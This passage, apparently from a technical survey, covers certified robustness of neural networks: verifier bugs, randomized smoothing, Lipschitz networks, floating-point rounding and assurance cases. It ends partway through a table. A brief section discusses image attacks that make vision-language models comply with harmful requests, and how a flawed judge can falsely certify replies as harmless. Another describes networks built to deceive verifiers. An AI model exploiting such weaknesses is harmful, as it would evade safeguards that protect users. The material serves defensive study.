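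On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example, so a counterexample was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT may use a better method, or it may have a bug. It gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks, so a developer shouldn't rely on its 77 extra proofs without an independent check.

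Two benchmarks address the problem directly. One encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, using a construction like that of Katz and colleagues. The other contains counterexamples that the designers planted where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs along with their answers, so that users can check a "proved" result without having to trust the tool.

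### Proofs about natural shifts

A budget such as 8/255 is easy to write down, but most natural changes are not. No simple formula describes every way snow can cover a road sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a generative model, a network that learns from examples how a shift changes images. For an image x, the set of shifted images is

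S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here G is the generative model. The vector z controls the shift, and μ and σ are its learned average and spread for that image. A larger δ allows a wider range of shifts. The verifier joins G and the classifier into a single network with z as the input. It must then prove that the classifier is right for every z of length at most δ, which is the same kind of problem as before.

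Image generators usually end in a smooth S-shaped function, which has no sharp bend at which to split. Wu and colleagues first enclose the curve between straight lines. If this produces a counterexample that does not hold for the real network, they tighten the enclosure around that point and try again.

The 2026 competition included a benchmark of this kind, in which the generative model slants handwritten digits to one side. Six tools solved all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 refutations. A proof means that the classifier is right on every image the generative model can produce within the limit. It covers real slanted digits only if the generative model can produce them.

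The verifier can't establish that the generative model represents real shifts accurately, so that needs separate evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model's quality, and they cite a theoretical result that a well-trained model will, with high probability, produce an image close to any real shifted one. But a classifier can be right on the generated image and wrong on a real one close to it, so the developer would also need to prove robustness to that remaining difference. And because the result holds only with high probability, the link between the guarantee and real images is a statistical claim, which needs evidence from a sample.

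Wu and colleagues point out that when verification fails, the developer can examine the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault. A successful proof provides no such example. A generative model that produces only mild slants would make proofs easier, and the result would look like a success. The developer, or preferably someone outside the team, should therefore measure how closely the model can reproduce real shifted images that were not used in training. A few lines of code can produce enough slanted digits for this test, but testing snow requires pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without snow.

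### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply together values that each depend on the input. This happens in the attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the others. In the networks above, each neuron instead adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so its value before the ReLU is a linear function of them.

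Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Then qk is at most q and also at most k. Either bound is linear, but each is loose in places, and the smaller of the two is not linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller one as q − ReLU(q − k). The verifier can then bound this ReLU as usual, which gives

qk ≤ q − α(q − k), for any slope α from 0 to 1

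An earlier method always used α = 0 in this example. Liu, Zhang and Zhao got tighter bounds on most of 1,400 verification tasks by choosing α to suit each case. Their networks, which included the small language model TinyBERT, classified texts as positive or negative. In May 2026, the researchers described transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

Their certificates cover small changes to the vectors of numbers that represent selected words, so they cover replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within ε of the original word's vector. They also examined only encoders, which can classify text, while chatbots use decoders to generate text.

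The networks in the competition are still small. Its vision transformers have two or three layers, and each pixel value may change by at most one step out of 255. Today's language models have billions of parameters. NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on methods for large GPT models.

Developers can also verify a small part of a language system. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier checked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs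 for the other 418 boxes cover only the small network, and they don't apply to a new rewording if the language model maps it to a point outside the box.

Even if verifiers could handle networks as large as a chatbot's, proving that a chatbot resists jailbreaks would require an exact description of the permitted prompts and the acceptable replies, but text has no agreed perturbation budget.

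## Building models whose robustness can be computed

Large networks are often too complicated for a verifier to analyze once they are trained. A developer can instead build a classifier for which a simple formula gives a radius around each input within which the answer can't change. Two kinds of classifier do this for full-size photographs. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, while Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Both usually measure changes to the input by Euclidean (ℓ2) distance.

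### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing works with any classifier f. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and runs f on all of them. It returns the class that f outputs most often.

Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, A, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier also answers A for every image closer to x than

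r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The developer needs only a lower limit on pA and an upper limit on pB, not their exact values. If σ is 0.5, pA is at least 0.99 and pB is at most 0.01, then r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

The theorem relies on the same overlap as Kumar and colleagues' bound for shifted data: a small change to x only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. Take the case of two classes, and suppose an attacker moves x by δ. All we know about f is that it answers A on at least 99% of the old cloud. The f that helps the attacker most would give the other answer, B, where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. That ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant in every direction perpendicular to it. The worst possible f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to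 δ, with B on the far side. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 standard deviations from x, and the attacker's move brings the center of the cloud closer to it:

new pA ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.5 lowers pA from 99% to 91% at worst, and moving it by 1 lowers pA to 63% at worst. Moving it by 1.16 can lower pA to 50%, where the majority may change.

No better formula is possible without more information about f, because this worst-case f fits the known probabilities and its majority changes just beyond r. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size or design.

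The classifier does have to cope with a lot of noise. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image a distance of about 194, well over a hundred times the certified radius in the example. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothed ImageNet classifiers classified 56.5% of photographs correctly when trained on noisy images and 0.4% when not.

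### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower confidence limit on pA. Reusing the first 100 could inflate the limit, because the class may have led in that sample by chance. They took pB to be at most 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower limit on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

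Suppose 99% of the copies are classified as A. With 100,000 copies, the developer can claim at 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 98.9%, which gives a radius of about 1.145 for σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on pA is about 97.6% and the radius is about 0.99.

The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If the classifier labels all n copies A, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), by the same calculation as the rule of three. For 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of about 3.8σ, even if the true radius is infinite. A million copies raise it only to about 4.35σ. To certify a large radius, a developer therefore has to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave ordinary accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%.

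Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that, at that speed, certifying all 50,000 photographs in the usual test set would take more than 1,500 hours. Researchers therefore usually certify a few hundred at most.

A system in use needs far fewer copies if it answers without calculating a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain more often with a change just inside the certified radius, because the theorem guarantees only that A remains the most likely class, and its lead may be too small for the sample to detect. A developer who counts abstentions as errors therefore can't rely on the certificate alone.

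Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 50,000 of them could include 50 false ones on average. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that higher confidence takes far more samples. But the formula suggests that, with 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the chance of error to one in a million would lower the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

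### Attempts to improve smoothing

Many recent systems remove the noise before classifying, by putting a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies, because f can include the denoiser. But the denoiser sometimes misestimates the noise and returns an altered picture. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that led to the most misleading pictures and trained the classifier on those pictures. On ImageNet they certified 74% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at a radius of 1. They tested only 100 photographs, so chance could move the second figure by about 9 points either way.

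*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might then change the image so that the system selects a different level, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem would no longer apply. The method therefore uses a second smoothed network to select the level and certifies that selection too. The final radius is the smaller of the certified radii for the noise level and the classification, and their error probabilities add.

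On ImageNet, this certified 48.0% at a radius of 1 and 17.0% at a radius of 2. A fixed level of 0.5 certified 52.4% at a radius of 1, and a fixed level of 1.0 certified 24.0% at a radius of 2. A developer who knows which radius the claim needs may therefore do better with a fixed level.

Park and colleagues reduce the computation by training a second network to predict the vote in a single run. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and subtract a safety margin, as in conformal prediction. The certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the figure from sampling, and after about 100,000 queries the method had saved as much computation as the extra training used. The guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the comparison images, and an attacked image may not. The second network also gives the final answer, so an attacker can try to fool it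 directly. The method is therefore better suited to estimating certified accuracy on ordinary test images than to defending a system.

Lin and colleagues cut the time per ImageNet photograph from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 seconds by replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image. Their accuracy figures look too high. On CIFAR-10, they report 85.4% accuracy before any attack with a classifier that had not trained on noisy images, while direct sampling gave 8.4% for a classifier trained without noise. An accurate shortcut should roughly agree with direct sampling, so the approximation probably fails at this noise level. Their proof limits the error of a later step in the calculation but not the error of the linear approximation, so the resulting radii are estimates rather than certificates.

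### Lipschitz networks

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier's top score is 0.6 above the next one, and this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2. An attacker then has to move the input by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3 to close the gap. In general,

r = margin / K

and the certified radius is the smallest r over all the other classes. This takes one run of the network, with no sampling and no chance of an unlucky vote.

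It is hard to find a K that is both valid and small. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it can be far too large, especially in a deep network, where the overestimates multiply. For example, one layer might double horizontal distances and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, and the calculated radius is only a quarter of the radius that the true constant would give.

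Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves every distance. No layer stretches a direction that the next one shrinks, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1 however many layers there are.

A network made only of orthogonal layers would amount to a single rotation, so it also needs nonlinear steps. LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, replaces three quarters of the numbers in each layer with their absolute values. Two absolute values are never further apart than the original numbers, so the constant stays at 1. Taking absolute values can shrink distances, so the bound for the whole network is not always exact, but the orthogonal layers don't make it any looser. To combine information from neighboring parts of an image, LipNeXt moves some of the numbers one position up, down, left or right,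 which only rearranges them.

Training usually destroys orthogonality, because an ordinary training step adds a small correction to each matrix. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. It approximates this rotation to save time, and after each pass through the training data it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This took little enough computation for Hu and colleagues to train networks with two billion parameters, compared with 51 to 86 million for the earlier Lipschitz networks in their ImageNet comparison.

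Separate LipNeXt models were trained on ImageNet for two radii. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the two-billion-parameter model had a certified accuracy of 41.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Its certified accuracy was half a percentage point higher than that of the best earlier network, although that network had used extra generated images and LipNeXt had not. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 22.4% and ordinary accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for the earlier network in the comparison.

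On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report these results:

| LipNeXt model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, the larger network did slightly worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

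### Which method certifies more?

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser and fixed noise, tested by Sun and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Smoothing with noise chosen for each image, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser and extra training, Hedayatnia and colleagues (100 photographs) | 79% | 64% |
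| LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

This is partly because smoothing can use the best existing networks. Sun and colleagues combined two pretrained networks, a classifier with 305 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million. A Lipschitz network needs a known Lipschitz constant for every layer, so its developer usually has to train it from scratch.

The two methods' results are closer on CIFAR-10. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, with 75.2% ordinary accuracy. The largest LipNeXt model certified 55.8% at a slightly smaller radius of 0.42, but its ordinary accuracy was 92.7%. If attacks are infrequent, the Lipschitz network may well be the better choice. It also needs far less computation, since smoothing runs the network thousands of times for every certificate.

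### What the radii mean in pixels

A radius of 1 sounds large when pixel values run from 0 to 1. It lets an attacker change one value by all 255 levels, or a hundred values by about 25 levels each. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224×224 color image, each value moves by only

255 / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 levels

which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. At LipNeXt's smaller radius of 36/255, the even change is about 0.09 levels. CIFAR-10 photographs have only 3,072 values, so a radius of 1 allows 4.6 levels each, and 36/255 allows 0.65.

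ℓ2 certificates are weak evidence of robustness to attackers with a per-pixel (ℓ∞) budget. An attacker who may change each of d values by up to ε can move the image a total distance of ε√d, so the certified radius must be at least that large. For the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, that is a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing could certify that radius only with a noise level of at least 1.6, which is more than the full range of a pixel value. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of their photographs at a radius of 3, about half the distance needed.

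Covering the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires a certified radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' method certified 8.8% of photographs at 1.75, whereas the best adversarially trained network classifies 73.7% correctly under attack at the 8/255 budget. The 73.7% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the gap shows that smoothing can currently prove only a small part of this robustness.

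Cohen and colleagues proved that if the developer knows only the class probabilities, the changes that Gaussian smoothing can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball, so a different formula for the same noise would not help. The formula can't make use of the limit on how much an ℓ∞ attacker can change each pixel. Verifiers can use this limit, and the CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. To cover the same budget, LipNeXt's certificates need an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43, where its certified accuracy is slightly below 55.8%.

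Higher resolution doesn't have to shrink the per-pixel budget. If a 56×56 image is enlarged to 224×224, each original pixel becomes 16, and averaging them reduces the noise to a quarter. The system can therefore tolerate four times as much noise and certify four times the radius. This exactly offsets the increase in the attacker's distance, which also grows by a factor of four (√16) for the same change to each pixel. The per-pixel budget still doesn't grow, however, and in practice researchers use similar noise levels, from 0.25 to 1.0, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give better results for other norms.

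### Text and generative models

Smoothing counts votes among a small set of possible answers, but a chatbot can phrase the same answer in countless ways. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a language-model judge that sorts replies into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless." The paper studies models that take both an image and a text prompt, because an attacker can alter the image to make such a model comply with a harmful request. The method adds noise to the image, leaves the text unchanged, and counts the judge's verdicts. A certificate means that no change to the image within the radius can turn a "harmless" majority into a "harmful" one.

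One test ran LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on a collection of harmful prompts. Using 100 noisy copies of each image gave about half the average radius that 10,000 copies gave, and took 2.8 seconds on four data-center graphics chips. Using 1,000 copies took about 38 seconds. For at least one prompt, the method could not certify a harmless majority because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy images.

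Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid with an imperfect judge if its error rate is below one half. Their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. Suppose instead that 60% of the replies are harmful, and the judge labels 40% of those as harmless but never mislabels a harmless reply. It will label 64% of all replies harmless, and with enough samples the method will wrongly certify that most replies are harmless. Even with a perfect judge, a majority is a low standard, since up to half of the replies to noisy images could still be harmful.

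The certificate also covers only small ℓ2 changes to the image. It doesn't apply if the user rewords the prompt, or if someone adds a large caption with new instructions to it.

The same caution applies to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which smooths a language-model system that detects intrusions in network traffic. The researchers ran ℓ∞ attacks with a budget numerically equal to the certified ℓ2 radius. The share of these attacks that the system withstood was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 points on one dataset. They describe this as a consistency check, not a proof, because the ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover all the changes that the ℓ∞ budget allows.

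Seferis and colleagues call the choice of noise for text prompts an open problem, but the theory of smoothing does not require continuous data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes smoothing to discrete changes and applies it to an attacker who alters training labels.

For text, the noise could blank out each word independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces m words, the noisy copies of the original and altered texts are the same whenever all m words are blanked, which happens with probability 0.9^m. The top class's vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^m. If that share was 95%, replacing five words leaves it at 54% or more, still a majority, so the answer can't change.

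A classifier might still recognize a negative film review from a tenth of its words, but a tenth of a short request rarely shows what the user wants. The certificate covers five replaced words but no inserted ones, and someone attempting a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

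## What a certificate does not say about the deployed system

A certificate can be correct even when the network's answer is wrong, and the product that runs the network may not behave exactly as the proof assumes.

### Stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that both right and wrong answers can be certified, so a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a version of the constant classifier that Tibo and colleagues counted as perfectly robust. It ignores its input and always gives the same class a probability of 0.75. With two classes and noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674), or about 0.34. If half the inputs belong to each class, the classifier is wrong half the time, and its wrong answers have the same certified radius as its right ones.

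An adversarial example can have a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 1.2, and the altered image gets a wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.5. Every image within 0.5 of the altered one gets the same wrong answer, so a change of 0.5 or less can't have caused the error. But nobody can tell from the certificate that the attacker made a larger change.

Certified accuracy counts only right answers, so comparing it with the share of inputs that have certificates shows how often stable answers are wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports both figures. On CIFAR-10, one network had certificates for 46.1% of test photographs but a certified accuracy of 36.0%, so about 22% of its answers with certificates were wrong. The certificates were still informative, because the network was wrong on about 60% of the photographs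 without them. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes, 20% of all test inputs had wrong answers with certificates.

Calculating these figures requires the correct labels, which nobody has yet for a live input. An error rate of 22% measured on ordinary photographs also doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chose. A product can reasonably send an uncertified input to a person, but it shouldn't skip other checks just because an input is certified.

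Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may provide "security theater", reassuring users so much that they neglect other defenses. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by arguing that the language of guarantees invites complacency. This claim about how people behave is plausible, but they call for studies of it and do not report one. They also note that attackers can use certified radii to rule out places to search, and recommend showing the radii only to people trusted with the model. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the radii anyway, so hiding them helps only against weaker attackers.

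### New inputs and other kinds of change

Each certificate covers the neighborhood of one input. Certified accuracy on a test set is an estimate of how often new inputs of the same kind will get a right answer with a certificate. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point, but that margin doesn't account for distribution shift. Certified accuracy also can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so even if the tumor detector that was only 70.3% accurate at a new hospital had come with certificates, its certified accuracy there would have been at most 70.3%.

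A developer can compute new certificates as inputs arrive if the method is fast enough. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, report about 8 milliseconds per answer for a Lipschitz method. The developer can count how many live inputs get certificates without labeling them, and a sudden drop is a useful warning. A steady count can't replace labeled examples, because a classifier that ignores its input would get a certificate for every input under any conditions.

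Most changes that weather or a real attacker would make also lie outside the certified range. Brightening a 224×224 color photograph by 5 of its 255 levels moves it an ℓ2 distance of 7.6. In the smoothing tests described earlier, most ImageNet photographs could not be certified even at a radius of 3. The brightening also exceeds the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, though a person might not notice it. In the verification competition's camera benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the camera turns by as little as 0.00025 degrees, far less than a pothole would tilt a car's camera.

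As with attack tests, a certificate in one norm may offer little protection against changes measured in another. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.03. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind don't cover attacks such as planting a hidden behavior during training or stealing the model.

If a formula describes the expected change, as with hue shifts, the developer can certify against that change directly. For other changes, the evidence has to come from attacks and from photographs taken in the relevant conditions, and the developer should list those changes separately from the certified ones when making the claim.

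### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but products use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Szász and colleagues give an example in which the order of operations changes the result:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

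In the first line, the computer works from left to right and rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, so the 1 disappears. A network adds long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs it handles at once. The same trained network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines.

Rounding can also break properties that look obvious. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic.

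Szász and colleagues built networks that classify handwritten digits normally in some computing environments and almost always wrongly in others. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was sound for all of these networks as deployed. All ten configurations failed on a network whose accuracy was 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. All ten also failed on a network that worked normally in all eight environments tested but would go wrong if a computer added its numbers in certain other orders.

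These networks were built to deceive, so the result matters most to someone who uses a model from an untrusted source. Murray tested the effect of rounding in ordinary networks and, on three of them, found counterexamples to certificates that assumed exact arithmetic, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. An attack on the test images found no counterexamples at the usual radii.

The results were worse after Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. This change lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the altered MNIST network, the attack refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates. On the CIFAR-10 network it refuted 370, or 7.9%, and it may have missed others. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they were almost the same in exact arithmetic.

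Murray's solution is to add an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz test. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the new test is

margin > K·ε + E

where E limits the total effect of rounding on the margin, both at the input and at every other input within ε. Rounding needs its own term because it can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant covers it. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's counterexamples had refuted.

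The allowance lowers certified accuracy, shown here for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. Fashion MNIST is a dataset of clothing pictures.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case allowance | Allowance based on measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
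| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic, which gave a tighter limit on E. The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Networks running in 64-bit arithmetic lose nothing, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no inputs. This seriously limits the method, because developers often run large networks at 16 bits or fewer.

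The method also assumes that the computer rounds each operation in the standard way. Some hardware and software combine operations or use special routines, and Murray leaves these cases to future work. Szász and colleagues expect that any practical solution will need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. Software that always uses the same order exists, but according to *TAO* (2025) it takes considerable engineering and slows the network down. A developer who relies on a certificate should therefore include the hardware, library, precision and batch size in the system description.

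### Bugs in verifiers and certifiers

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers with hidden counterexamples like those in the 2026 competition. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at chosen points while resisting attacks elsewhere, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. A verifier that reports "proved" for a region containing one of these has a bug.

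Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small block of values with its mean. Both used the same software library, which was written for blocks that sit side by side and gave wrong bounds without a warning when the blocks overlapped or had gaps between them. The library's developers have fixed the bug, but agreement between two verifiers is still weak evidence if they share code.

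A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, reported false proofs for 90% of the planted cases on one vision transformer and all of them on another. The cause is still unknown. In that year's competition, Marabou had reported proofs for every question about vision transformers, and the organizers later found that result unsound.

Passing this benchmark is limited evidence that a verifier is sound. The benchmark's networks take at most 75 input values, and a verifier that times out also passes.

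Tobler and colleagues found serious bugs in an existing certifier for Lipschitz networks. For an MNIST network whose weights they had deliberately rescaled, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. One bug caused this by making the Lipschitz constant K far too small, and therefore the certified radius, margin/K, far too large. Another bug made the certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

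They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs that code meets its specification. They also changed the calculation of K to approach a layer's true constant from above, so that stopping early only makes the certificates more conservative. The usual method approaches the constant from below and can make K too small if stopped early. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was only 0.22 percentage points lower than with the old certifier.

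Calculating K for that network took 19 hours. Murray's later program does the corresponding step in 19.5 seconds. Murray checked the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but the program itself is unverified Python. It accounts for rounding in the network, which the earlier, verified certifier ignores, so a developer choosing between the two has to give up either verified code or the treatment of rounding.

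Verified code also depends on the tools that check and compile it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes automated tests that found soundness bugs in commercial tools for checking hardware designs, and similar testing of Dafny's verifier and compiler. If the compiler translates verified code incorrectly, the guarantee no longer holds. The article expresses doubt about how much danger such bugs pose in practice.

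Checkable proofs, the competition organizers' long-term goal, offer another approach. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs that list every case the verifier considered. For each final case, the proof gives multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≥ 3 to −x ≥ −2 gives 0 ≥ 1, so no x satisfies both. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) does this arithmetic with exact fractions, so that rounding can't cause a mistake to be missed. Checking a proof is easier than proving a whole verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), for instance, covers only one component of the verifier VeRAPAk.

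### The rest of the product

A certificate usually covers changes to the network's input, but an attacker changes the product's input, which the product may process before passing it to the network. Suppose preprocessing divides every pixel value by 0.25. A certified radius of 1 at the network's input then covers a change of only 0.25 in the original image. If the product first crops the photograph around an object, a small change to the photograph might move the crop and change the network's input by far more than the certified radius. The developer should therefore certify these steps together with the network, or prove a limit on how much they can enlarge a change.

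As with shift tests, a developer who retrains a network, or compresses it to use fewer bits, has to certify it again. With Murray's method, the calculations for a new network take between a few seconds and about three minutes, and each certificate then takes at most 16 milliseconds. Recertifying after every update takes much longer with a verifier that can take up to 1,000 seconds on a single image.

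Developers can sometimes verify more of the system at once. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines a network with a controller and the equations for how the controlled object moves. The verifier must determine whether a safety condition holds for every state within stated bounds, not just near test examples. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the condition in six and refuting it in six. But each state consists of only two to six numbers, and the proofs apply to a real machine only if the equations describe it accurately.

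Other failures occur outside the network. If someone swaps two patients' X-rays in a hospital's archive, a certified classifier may give a correct and stable diagnosis for each image, but each patient will get the other's diagnosis.

Cullen and colleagues want developers to treat certificates as one part of an organization's security, alongside automated screening and human operators, but they don't specify how the other parts should use a certified radius. Developers could send every input without a certificate to a person, but this can create a lot of work. In Murray's CIFAR-10 test, 54% of the photographs had no certificate even when the certifier assumed exact arithmetic, and 81% had none with the worst-case allowance for rounding.

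## Assembling evidence into a case that outsiders can check

A claim about a whole product usually needs several kinds of evidence and an argument that connects them. Engineers write these down as an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars and medical systems now write them too.

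The developer breaks the main claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. At each step, the developer has to explain why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. The developer also lists the case's assumptions and the known doubts about it, which engineers call defeaters, both answered and open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example table of doubts about a company's AI agents. One is that two of the claims rest on the same test method, so they don't support each other independently. Another is that employees may change their behavior as they get used to the agents. That doubt is left open, with a note that more evidence can't resolve it.

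### A worked case

Northfield is an invented network of 12 clinics that photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. A classifier decides which patients need to see a specialist. Its developer claims:

*From January to June 2027, at every Northfield clinic, version 4.2 gives a wrong answer without an alert to at most 5% of patients. When photographs fall outside the tested range, staff review at least 85% of them.*

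The tested range is adults photographed in normal lighting with the two camera models the clinics own. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) gives two reasons for such an alert: users make mistakes, such as loading the wrong type of image, and a prediction on an unfamiliar image can harm a patient.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic runs version 4.2 | Nightly check of the model file and settings | All 12 match | Other software may alter the photographs first |
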